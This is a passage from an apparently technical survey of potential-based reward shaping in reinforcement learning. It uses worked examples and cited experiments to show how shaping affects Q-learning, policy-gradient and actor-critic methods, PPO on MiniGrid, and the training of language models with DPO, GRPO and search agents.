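Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state and outputs an estimate for each action. Every update adjusts weights that many states share. Grzes and Kudenko (2009) point out in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that it isn't obvious how to make such a network start from given values, and that those values would change rapidly once training began. Shaping is easier because it adds the extra reward at every step.

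The equivalence still holds if the designer leaves the rewards unchanged and adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a term that training can't change. The errors are then the same as with shaped rewards, and the added term doesn't alter how each weight affects the output, so this network and one trained on shaped rewards make the same updates if they start with the same weights. Training the network to imitate Φ beforehand is different, because it changes the weights and therefore how later updates spread between states.

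Shared weights can even make shaping matter after convergence. For an extreme case, take a learner that has a separate entry for A but only a single number, w, for both B and the action at m. It updates w equally often for both, in small steps, so w settles where the two errors add up to zero:

$$(0.9\varphi+0.9w-w)+(2-\varphi-w)=0,\qquad w=\frac{2-0.1\varphi}{1.1}.$$

Without shaping, w is about 1.82 and the learner takes B. At φ = 10, the correct values are 1.8 for B and −8 for the action at m, and w can't fit both. The compromise is w = 0.91, which is below A's value of 1, so the learner takes A, the near route, however long it trains and whatever its starting w. Real networks have far more capacity, but under shaping they must fit Q − Φ, which may be easier or harder to fit than Q.

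Müller and Kudenko also tested constant shifts with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, averaging ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, so the formula suggests a bias of about −1. Biases of zero or less led to faster learning and a better policy than no shaping, while positive biases led to almost complete failure. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, so the formula suggests a bias of about 1. That bias worked best, and zero was the only other bias with which the agent reliably solved the task. The untrained networks' outputs varied between about −1 and 1, and Müller and Kudenko did not try to match the bias to them. These experiments therefore test the correction for the task's reward more than the correction for initial values.

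### How much experience a potential can save

There are some guarantees about learning time, mostly for learners with optimistic initial values. Wiewiora cites older results for tasks in which an agent has to find a goal. If the initial values are too low, the time the agent takes to first reach the goal can be exponential in the number of states and actions. If the initial values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. A badly chosen potential can therefore delay learning by much more than a few sweeps.

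The same requirement appears for learners that build a model of their environment. R-max, the best-known of these, estimates rewards and transitions from experience and plans with them. Until it has tried an action often enough in a state, it assigns that action the highest possible value. With high probability, it acts noticeably worse than optimally on only a polynomial number of steps. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted shaping to model-based learners and, according to Grzes and Kudenko, proved that R-max keeps this guarantee if Φ(s) is at least as high as the optimal value of every state, a condition known as admissibility. With a lower potential, the planner might reject a good route without trying it. On a map, computing values as though there were no walls or accidents gives an admissible potential, because ignoring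 them can't lower the values.

Admissibility preserves the guarantee, but how much experience does a better potential save? Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give bounds for learners that start with an optimistic estimate U(s, a) of every action value. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which the learner falls short of optimal by more than ε is at most of the order

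$$\frac{V_{\max}^3\,S\,N}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^3}\ \text{ for R-max},\qquad \frac{V_{\max}^3\sum_{s,a}\big[U(s,a)-V_\star(s)\big]_+}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^4}\ \text{ for Delayed Q-learning}.$$

V_max is an upper limit on U, S is the number of states, and N is the number of state–action pairs where U is at least V⋆(s) − ε. The plus sign means negative differences count as zero. Delayed Q-learning is a variant that changes an entry only after several experiences.

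A potential gives all the actions in a state the same starting value. If it is admissible, U(s, a) = Φ(s) is never below V⋆(s), so N includes every action in every state. A better potential can then improve the R-max bound only by lowering V_max. In the Delayed Q-learning bound, lowering the potential towards V⋆ always shrinks the sum. Both bounds describe the worst case, and Strehl and colleagues warn that they can be too pessimistic for practical problems. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim derive optimistic potentials from recorded data instead of expert knowledge, and prove a better regret bound for a learner that uses them to explore optimistically.

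Müller and Kudenko's shift instead starts the Q-table low, so the learner follows the potential and leaves much of the environment untried. Learning is fast if the potential leads the learner in the right direction, as one based on distance to the goal does on an open grid. The guarantees for optimistic learners don't cover a table that starts low.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) argue in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that even a good potential may not speed up learning, because the algorithm still has to learn the long-term consequences of its actions from experience. They deliberately make the learner short-sighted. Given a guess h(s) of the optimal state value, the learner discounts by λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and receives an extra (1 − λ)γh(s′) at each step. λ rises towards 1 during training, which gradually removes both changes. When λγ is 0.4, the far route in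 the two-route example is worth 0.8 + 0.5h(m), the same as the myopic agent's value under shaping, apart from the shared −ψ.

Cheng and colleagues split the learner's shortfall into an error from solving this altered problem imperfectly and a bias from having altered it. If h is within ε of V⋆, up to a constant, the bias is at most

$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the loss bound is about 3.5 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 0.5 it is 255, which is uninformative because the largest possible value is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to h changes neither part of the shortfall. This doesn't contradict Müller and Kudenko, because their experiments measured how long a learner with a fixed starting point needs to find a good policy, while the theorem concerns how good a given policy is.

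Cheng and colleagues found that plain shaping did worse than no shaping in simulated robot control. They used soft actor-critic, which trains networks for action values and for the policy, and ran each test with 30 random seeds. They think shaping did worse because it changed the scale of the rewards, to which such algorithms are very sensitive, and because plain shaping doesn't shorten the horizon. However, they tuned the learning rates and the discount factor for the unshaped algorithm, and those settings may not have suited the shaped version.

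Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that a good value estimate can shrink the part of an environment that a learner has to explore. They assume a finite set of states, episodes of fixed length, a known reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, and an estimate Ṽ such that V⋆(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state (here β is a factor of at least 1 that allows for error, not the softmax parameter). Their learner gives rarely tried actions a bonus scaled by Ṽ and caps its value for each state at βṼ(s). If an action leads only to states whose capped values are too low to make up for choosing it, the learner soon stops taking that action and stops visiting the states it could reach only that way. The main term of the regret bound then depends on the number of remaining states.

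Simulations in small mazes fit this account. The estimate helped greatly in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal lay on one side, because the learner could ignore the other half. It helped much less when the agent started at one end and the goal was at the other, since there was little to rule out. Gupta and colleagues made each estimate by scaling V⋆ in every state by a random factor within a limited range, so the tests don't show what happens when the estimate is badly wrong.

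Despite the paper's title, the learner uses Ṽ in its bonuses and caps, not in a potential-based reward. Adding a constant to Ṽ would loosen every cap, but it would not affect a Q-learner with a compensated initial table. The bound does not carry over to a Q-learner that receives Ṽ as a shaped reward, because that learner has no caps with which to rule out half a maze.

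## Policy-gradient training stopped before it converges

A Q-learner that stops early still carries traces of its starting table, so shaping changes what it does. It is tempting to conclude that every learner stopped early must react to shaping. Policy-gradient methods are an exception, at least on paper. They adjust the policy directly, moving its parameters θ in the direction in which the expected return J(θ) rises fastest. Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same constant, the average potential of the starting states:

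$$J'(\theta)=J(\theta)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)],\qquad \nabla J'(\theta)=\nabla J(\theta).$$

The starting state doesn't depend on θ, so the constant has no gradient. Two learners that start from the same parameters and follow the exact gradient, one with the original reward and one with a shaped reward, therefore take the same first step. Their parameters still match after it, so every later step is the same too, and their policies are identical whenever training stops.

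In the two-route example, let a single parameter θ set the probability of the far route B to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is 1 + 0.8p − ψ, and its slope in θ, 0.8p(1 − p), does not depend on ψ. Starting at even odds, a learner that takes five steps of size 1 therefore reaches p = 0.720 under every potential, even though it is still far from converged, with a regret of 0.22. The argument also covers momentum and the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy, because both methods use the reward only through this gradient.

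For this invariance to hold, the return must use the same γ as the shaping term. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derive the same invariance from the fact that shaping does not change the advantages. But they aim to maximise the undiscounted total reward and use γ only to reduce noise. The shaping terms do not cancel in the exact gradient of that total. With γ = 0.99, every state between the first and the last adds −0.01Φ(s) to the total.

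### Shaping as a baseline

The exact gradient averages over every possible episode, so in practice learners estimate it from samples. A classic method, REINFORCE, plays an episode and then, for each step, multiplies the gradient of log π(a|s) by the return from that step onwards. Actions that precede high returns become more likely.

Shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s), so each step now contributes

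$$\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t-\Phi(s_t)\big),$$

where G_t is the original return. A number that depends on the state but not on the action, subtracted in this way, is a baseline. It doesn't affect the average of the estimate, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. A good baseline can greatly reduce the variance, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, and the usual choice is an estimate of the state's value. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, rely on this identity when they train language models on a shaped reward with REINFORCE. They avoid methods that must learn state values, because those values would have to fit the shifted returns.

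In the two-route example at even odds, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for the near route A. The estimate is therefore 0.5(1.8 − ψ) after B and −0.5(1 − ψ) after A. Its average is 0.2 for every ψ, and its variance is (1.4 − ψ)²/4. The potential of m has no effect because the agent has no choice there. The table shows the results of one step of size 1 after a single episode.

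| ψ | Variance | Probability of B after trying A | After trying B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.378 | 0.711 | 0.544 |
| −2 | 2.89 | 0.182 | 0.870 | 0.526 |

At ψ = 1.4, the potential equals the current value of s0, and one episode gives the exact gradient. At ψ = −2, the learner takes a large step towards whichever route it tried. The average change in θ is the same across the rows, but the average probability differs because p is a curved function of θ. Larger batches shrink the difference. With 1,000 episodes per update, the standard deviation at ψ = −2 is 0.054, compared with a gradient of 0.2, so the learner nearly follows the exact gradient and is nearly invariant.

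With small batches, noise can determine where a learner ends up. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0 and end the episode. They used the natural policy gradient with a baseline of −1, which is the same as shaping with a potential of −1 at the start and changes the rewards to 2 and 1. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 per cent of 100 runs settled on the worse action.

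The runs got stuck because both actions now look rewarding, so trying either one makes the learner more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour, and prove that with any fixed negative baseline the learner can go on choosing the worse action forever. This can't happen with the original rewards, because the worse action gives a reward of 0 and trying it doesn't change the policy. The learner can get stuck permanently because the natural gradient takes larger steps for rarely chosen actions. They prove a convergence result for the ordinary policy gradient in the same problem, but a learner that would eventually recover can still be choosing the wrong action when training stops.

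Variance alone doesn't explain these failures. Chung and colleagues also compared two baselines, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one below it by the same amount, so their gradients were equally noisy. In a problem with three actions, some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all runs with the higher one found the best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that a value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. The sign of a potential therefore matters, because a high potential at the start makes every action seem worse than expected and keeps the learner trying others, as a constant potential of 2 did for the greedy Q-learner.

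### A critic that starts at zero

Full returns are noisy even with a good baseline, so most policy-gradient methods also train a critic, V̂. The simplest version judges an action by its one-step error,

$$\delta=r+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat V(s),$$

which on average equals the advantage if the critic is correct. At the beginning of training it isn't. If V̂ is zero everywhere, the error is just the immediate reward. In the two-route example that gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and at even odds the average update changes θ by −0.25, away from the better route. With φ = 2 and ψ = 0 the errors are 1 and 1.8, and the average update is +0.2, the same as the exact gradient.

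Now start the critic at −Φ, so that V̂(m) = −2. The error for B becomes 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, and the update is −0.25 again. In general, a critic of V̂ − Φ cancels the shaping term exactly:

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\big(\hat V(s')-\Phi(s')\big)-\big(\hat V(s)-\Phi(s)\big)=\delta.$$

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* presents this identity as the actor-critic form of Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values. As with the Q-tables, the two critics stay offset by Φ throughout training if they use the same step size.

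The table shows the probability that each of four learners takes B in the two-route example, over up to five updates. The batches are large enough to remove sampling noise, the step size is 1, and ψ is zero. Each update moves V̂(m) halfway to the actual reward from m.

| Learner | After 1 update | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, any potential | 0.550 | 0.720 |
| One-step errors, no shaping | 0.438 | 0.531 |
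| One-step errors, φ = 2 | 0.550 | 0.720 |
| One-step errors, φ = −2 | 0.332 | 0.320 |

All four learners eventually prefer B, because the critic's value for m approaches 2 − φ, which cancels the potential. But the policy adjusts more slowly than the critic. By the fifth update, the learner with φ = −2 has moved toward B twice, and it still takes the near route two times out of three.

### Generalised advantage estimation

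One-step errors depend heavily on the critic. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues analysed and popularised, reduces this dependence by adding up later errors as well, with weights that shrink at every step:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At λ = 0 this is the one-step error. At λ = 1 it is the full return minus the critic's value for the current state, so an inaccurate critic adds no bias. Values in between add some bias but give a less noisy estimate than λ = 1.

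Schulman and colleagues interpret this formula as reward shaping. The one-step error is the original reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the critic. The sum then discounts these shaped rewards by γλ, which is steeper than the γ in the shaping term. The steeper discount makes the learner myopic, and the method compensates by using the critic, the best potential it has. If the critic were correct, the later errors would average to zero, so the steeper discount would remove only noise.

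A designer's own potential goes through the same steep discount. If the critic has not yet learned to offset it, the formula for myopic agents says that shaping adds

$$-\Phi(s_t)+\gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 1}(\gamma\lambda)^{l-1}\,\Phi(s_{t+l})$$

to the estimated advantage. The first term is a baseline. The second depends on the route and disappears only at λ = 1. In the two-route example with a critic of zero, the lead of B over A is 1.8λ − 1 + 0.9(1 − λ)φ. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, this is 0.71 + 0.045φ, so φ would have to fall below about −16 to reverse the first update.

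Most tasks have much longer delays. At λ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps away keeps only 8 per cent of its proper discounted weight until the critic learns to anticipate it. Until then, a potential can easily dominate the update. Setting λ to 1 would avoid this but make the updates noisy again. In simulated pole balancing and two-legged walking, Schulman and colleagues got the best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 and found the bias at λ = 0 excessive.

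### Rescaled rewards and time limits

Many implementations also rescale rewards during training. One common routine keeps a running discounted total of each episode's rewards and divides every reward by the standard deviation of that total. Shaping shifts complete returns by a constant, but it can make the running total vary widely within an episode. In the two-route example at even odds, the standard deviation is 0.82 without shaping and 10.3 with φ = −20. After division, the gap between the routes is 0.98 without shaping and 0.08 with it. Even a learner that followed the exact gradient would take first steps about 13 times smaller under the shaped reward.

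Optimisers such as Adam adapt to the typical size of the gradient and undo much of such a uniform change. They don't restore the critic identity, though. The critic now needs an offset of Φ divided by the current scale, and the scale drifts as the policy changes. (Some methods for language models normalise rewards within a group of answers instead.)

Time limits cause errors when the potential at the cut-off doesn't match how the learner values the future there. Grześ's rule of setting the potential to zero at a cut-off suits a learner that also values the future at zero. But if the learner adds the critic's estimate of the future, the potential must keep its ordinary value. Suppose the limit cuts the far route short at m. With the critic's correct estimate of 2 − φ, the return is 0.9φ + 0.9(2 − φ) = 1.8, which is the right value. A learner that treats the cut-off as an end but keeps φ gets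 0.9φ, so its return for the route depends only on the potential.

### A pre-registered test with PPO

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much this matters in practice. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular policy-gradient method that limits how far each batch of data can move the policy. They estimated advantages as described above, with λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. They fixed the conditions, measures and main statistical tests in advance and trained 160 agents for 3 million steps each.

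The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. An agent must cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the other through the only opening in a line of obstacles. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where entering the lava ends the episode without a reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 area around it, and the map changes every episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × steps/324, with a limit of 324 steps.

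Some agents received only this task reward. Others also received a shaping reward whose potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. The distance was either the straight-line distance or the shortest path around obstacles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar summarised learning by the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over all of training. Each entry below averages ten runs, with the number of runs that never learned in brackets.

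| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the task reward alone by 0.27 with the larger view (p = 0.0499, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance) and by 0.35 with the smaller one (p = 0.007). It also beat the straight-line potential, by 0.39 and 0.34 respectively. Agents with the task reward alone mostly failed because they never found the gap in the lava, which the shortest path leads straight through. In 88 per cent of the episodes in which they ran out of time, they had not crossed the lava line.

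The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit in either task. *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports the same result for PPO in more complex navigation tasks. In those tasks, a potential that the agent learned from its own experience almost doubled the score.

With the small view on SimpleCrossing, the straight-line potential clearly slowed learning (by 0.12, p = 0.002). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* claims that an inaccurate potential can only reduce the gain in learning speed and doesn't risk a worse policy. The theorem supports this for learners that converge, but a learner with a fixed budget can end up performing worse than it would have without shaping.

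Shaping also made more episodes end in lava early in training. During the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 view, the share of LavaCrossing episodes that ended in lava was 0.225 with the task reward alone, 0.289 with the shortest-path potential and 0.533 with the straight-line potential. With the 5×5 view, the shares were 0.187, 0.430 and 0.582. This is probably because the potential jumps to zero when an episode ends, which gives a step into lava a larger immediate reward than a step towards the goal. An agent whose critic doesn't yet predict the loss of the goal reward learns to step into the lava.

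Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage this by lowering the straight-line potential next to lava. The change made no difference to learning, and the death rate was 0.563. This may be because, under the formula, a lower potential beside the lava makes the final jump to zero larger. It also penalises the opening, which lies in the same row.

The three failures with the shortest-path potential on SimpleCrossing are harder to explain. These agents moved in loops until time ran out. When the potential is negative, an agent that stands still receives (γ − 1)Φ(s), a small positive reward, at every step. In the failed runs, total undiscounted reward was higher in episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). To test whether the reward for standing still caused the failures, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal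 state, which turns that reward into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before, so the small reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation.

The shift also penalizes inexperienced agents that stumble on the goal late. On these maps the shortest path is 12 squares, so the last step into the goal now loses 11/12 of a point. The task reward shrinks with time, and after more than 30 steps it is smaller than that loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* avoids this by keeping the potential below a fixed goal reward, but here the goal reward isn't fixed. Müller and Kudenko's advice on shifting potentials therefore needs care in tasks that give smaller rewards for late success.

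Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes, neither of which they tested. Reward rescaling may distort the shaping signal, or the critic may be unable to learn the offset it needs. The second seems plausible because the potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map, while the critic receives only the local view. Two places that look identical can have different potentials, and the critic cannot learn to subtract both. If so, part of the potential stays in the advantage estimates however long training lasts. However, the pre-registered test found no evidence that view size changes the benefit of shaping, though its intervals were wide.

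The study's authors state other limits. They used one PPO configuration without tuning it for each reward, two small tasks and ten runs per condition. The shortest-path potential also gives the learner information about the map that the other agents never receive, so the experiment can't separate the value of that information from the value of delivering it through shaping. The results on deaths and loops are exploratory. Another 20 runs, included only as a control, used a bonus for progress without a penalty for retreat, which is not potential-based. None of these runs learned.

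### Predicting when shaping will help

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property of a task that predicts how well deep reinforcement learning will do. They built complete tables of 155 deterministic benchmark problems and trained PPO and DQN on each for 5 million steps. In 104 of the problems, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51.

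The effective horizon extends this idea. Take a simple algorithm that works through an episode one step at a time. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

$$H=\min_k\,\big(k+\log_A m_k\big),$$

where m_k is the smallest number of continuations that finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The experience needed grows with A^H instead of A^T, where T is the length of the episode. Across the problems that PPO solved, bounds based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experience it needed.

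Laidlaw and colleagues then made 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid problems. The correlation between the change in learning time predicted by the effective horizon and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. They call these predictions accurate, which seems too strong. For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, while measures that ignore rewards, and so predict no change, were off by a factor of 1.3. The effective horizon gives some indication of which versions gain more, but not of how much they gain.

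Strict shaping, in which the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, can't change the effective horizon. The simple algorithm compares complete returns from the same state, and shaping lowers all of them by the same Φ(s), so the algorithm makes the same choices from the same samples. Laidlaw and colleagues describe shaping as turning a task with one rewarded action sequence into a task where every correct action is rewarded. Strict shaping can't do this for complete returns, because failed episodes all have the same return both before and after shaping. The predicted changes in the effective horizon must come from somewhere else, perhaps from potentials left over at the time limit or from the bounds used in place of the exact H. PPO and DQN can respond to strict shaping because, unlike the simple algorithm, they rely on learned value estimates.

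Those estimates can serve as the potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ(s) to η times the learner's current estimate of the state's value, so the potential changes throughout training. They tested this mainly on DQN, which is not a policy-gradient method, in 40 Atari games. With the best η for each game, performance improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and got worse in 6. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six values of η using the same five runs that they report. They also found that the method improved TD3, which trains a policy and a critic together, on a pendulum swing-up task.

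No fixed potential has the same effect on learning. For a critic that learns state values from one-step errors, Adamczyk and colleagues show that this kind of shaping is the same as multiplying the learning rate and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. In the two-route example with a learning rate of 0.5, the unshaped critic's value for m goes from 0 to 1 on the first update, halfway to the correct value of 2. With η = 1 it also goes to 1, but the correct value is now 1 because the potential supplies the other 1. With η = 4 the effective learning rate is 2.5, and the estimates swing above and below the correct value with growing errors.

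The Atari learners updated action values, for which the equivalence includes an extra term, so a larger learning rate can't fully explain their results. The proof of convergence covers only η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), about 0.005 at the γ = 0.99 used in the games, but the best overall results came at η near 2.

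## Training language models with shaped rewards

Developers often train language models with the policy-gradient methods of the previous section. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup for a model that can also search Wikipedia, with the search results added to the text. The discount factor γ is usually 1, and the reward usually comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

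Whether shaping affects this kind of training depends mainly on whether the method scores whole answers or single steps.

### Scoring whole answers

If a whole answer y to a prompt x counts as one action, every episode has a single step. The potential at the end is zero, so shaping changes the reward from r(x, y) to r(x, y) − Φ(x), where the offset Φ(x) depends only on the prompt.

Training usually also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π₀. The best policy is then proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(βr(x, y)), and the offset cancels as it does in any softmax. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built a training method on this fact in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same best policy. They also predict the same human choices between two answers, because in the standard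 model those choices depend only on the difference between the answers' rewards. From each class of equivalent rewards, the method uses the one that equals log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))/β for its own best policy π. It can therefore train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

The two-route example illustrates this if its routes are the only possible answers to a prompt, with rewards of 1 and 1.8. If the reference model gives each route a probability of 0.5 and β = 1, the best policy gives the far route a probability of 0.690. The method's own rewards are then log(0.310/0.5) = −0.48 and log(0.690/0.5) = 0.32. These are the original rewards minus 1.48, so the method in effect uses a potential of 1.48 for the prompt.

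The best policy says little about a model whose training stops early. But one popular method ignores the offset during training too. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and gives every token of answer i the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where R_i is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Suppose that three of four sampled answers take the near route and one takes the far route:

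| Potential of the prompt | Scores | Mean | Score minus mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 3 | −2, −2, −2, −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The offset moves the mean as much as it moves each score, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Given the same random numbers, a model trained with the offset and one trained without it make the same update at every step, so they are identical whenever training stops. With REINFORCE, by contrast, a potential at the start changed the noise in each update.

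*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a weighted version of the mean for agents that work in several turns. Each answer's score counts once per turn, so answers with more turns have more influence on the mean. An offset that depends only on the prompt still cancels, because it shifts each answer's score and the weighted mean by the same amount.

The mean has to come from answers to the same prompt. Suppose a batch contains two prompts with offsets of 0 and 10. Subtracting the mean of the whole batch makes answers to the first prompt score 5 points too low and answers to the second 5 points too high. The average update is still correct, but it is much noisier. Capping the scores before subtracting the mean is worse. With a cap of 1.5 and an offset of +1, the two routes score 2 and 2.8, both become 1.5, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

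### Potentials on partial answers

A designer can also give a potential to every partial answer. Because the state contains all the text so far, this potential can depend on the entire history. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the usual conditions on the discount and the final potential to this case. The shaping rewards of a complete answer then add up to −Φ(x), just as if only the prompt had a potential. The potentials in between therefore do not affect a method that first adds up all the rewards of an answer, such as ordinary GRPO.

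Shaping is also unusually flexible in text generation, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. A designer can move reward around within an answer in any way, provided that the extra rewards have the same total for every complete answer to the prompt. The potential at any point in an answer is the sum of the extra rewards so far minus that total, so it is zero at the end of every answer. For example, a designer could add a reward of 0.5 as soon as a proof contains a key lemma, but would then have to deduct 0.5 at the end, even if the proof fails.

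*Length Value Model* (2026) uses this to distinguish shaping from a length penalty. A penalty for long answers changes what the model is trained to do, but shaping with a potential based on a separate model of answer length changes only the timing of the reward, as long as the potential stays fixed while the policy trains.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) rewards correct answers for the quality of their reasoning, scored between 0 and 1, and presents a proof that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof covers a reward for each step that equals the change in the quality score. But when the paper adds up these rewards over an answer, it doesn't deduct the final score, because it sets the potential at the end to that score instead of zero. With equal weight on correctness and quality and no discounting, a correct answer with a quality of 0.4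 earns 0.7 and one with a quality of 0.8 earns 0.9, although both earn 1 under the original reward.

A policy that is optimal under this new reward still gives correct answers wherever it can, but many policies that were optimal before no longer are. The potential also depends on whether the finished answer will be correct, which a partial answer doesn't determine. The bonus is useful only because the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the last step deducted the quality score, all correct answers would score the same again, and GRPO would not reinforce the better-argued ones over the others.

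### What survives when a method normalises single steps

Many developers want to reward individual steps, so that a good search in a failed attempt still gets some credit. Xie and colleagues describe one such estimator, MT-GRPO, for an agent with two turns. Each attempt i earns a reward r_i for its first turn and an outcome reward R_i at the end. The advantage of the first turn is

$$A_i^{(1)}=w\,\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}+(1-w)\,\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

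with a weight w between 0 and 1, and the second turn gets only the outcome part.

Now let r_i be a shaping reward, Φ(s_i) − Φ(x), where s_i is the text after the first turn. The potential of the prompt cancels, since all the attempts share it. The first part becomes

$$w\,\frac{\Phi(s_i)-\text{mean}(\Phi)}{\text{std}(\Phi)},$$

and nothing cancels this term. In ordinary shaping, the agent would lose Φ(s_i) again in the second turn, and the return of the first turn would include that loss. Here the first turn's shaping reward counts alone. Adding the later loss to the outcome reward would not repair this, because the formula divides the two parts by different standard deviations.

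The division has another odd effect. In the group of four from before, only the far-route answer passes through m, so only it earns a reward for reaching m. With w = 0.5 the first-turn advantages are:

| Potential of m | Far-route answer | Each near-route answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | −0.29 |
| 0.01 or 100 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| −0.01 or −100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sign of the potential matters, so even a potential of −0.01 stops the model from learning anything from this group. At any w above 0.5, it would push the model towards the near route. For the planners and learners in earlier sections, by contrast, a small enough potential made almost no difference.

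Adding up all the later steps does not guarantee invariance either. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO, contains a version for step rewards. It subtracts one common mean, taken over all the steps in the group, from each step's reward. It then divides by the standard deviation and gives each token the sum of the results for the steps still to come. Before the division, shaping changes the advantage at the start of answer i by

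$$-\Phi(x)\Big(1-\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\Big),$$

where n_i is the answer's number of steps and n̄ is the group's average. If all answers have the same number of steps, this is zero. In the group above, the near-route answers have one step and the far-route answer has two, so a potential ψ on the prompt changes their advantages by −0.2ψ and +0.6ψ. Even an offset that depends only on the prompt can therefore make a model prefer longer or shorter answers.

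### Agents that search for answers

*TIPS* keeps the exact shaping form. Xie and colleagues trained models to answer questions with up to four searches. Their potential for a text S is

$$\Phi(S)=\log\sum_m p_{\text{teach}}(A^{(m)}\mid S),$$

the log-probability that a teacher model would now write one of the accepted answers A^(m). The teacher is a frozen copy of the model in training, which they refresh every so often. Each turn earns α times the change in Φ, and they set the last potential to zero.

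Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 1 per cent after reading the question, 10 per cent after one search and 50 per cent after a second. With α = 0.1, the searches receive rewards of 0.23 and 0.16, and the final turn receives 0.07. If neither search had changed the probability, both would have received zero and the final turn 0.46. The total is 0.46 in both cases.

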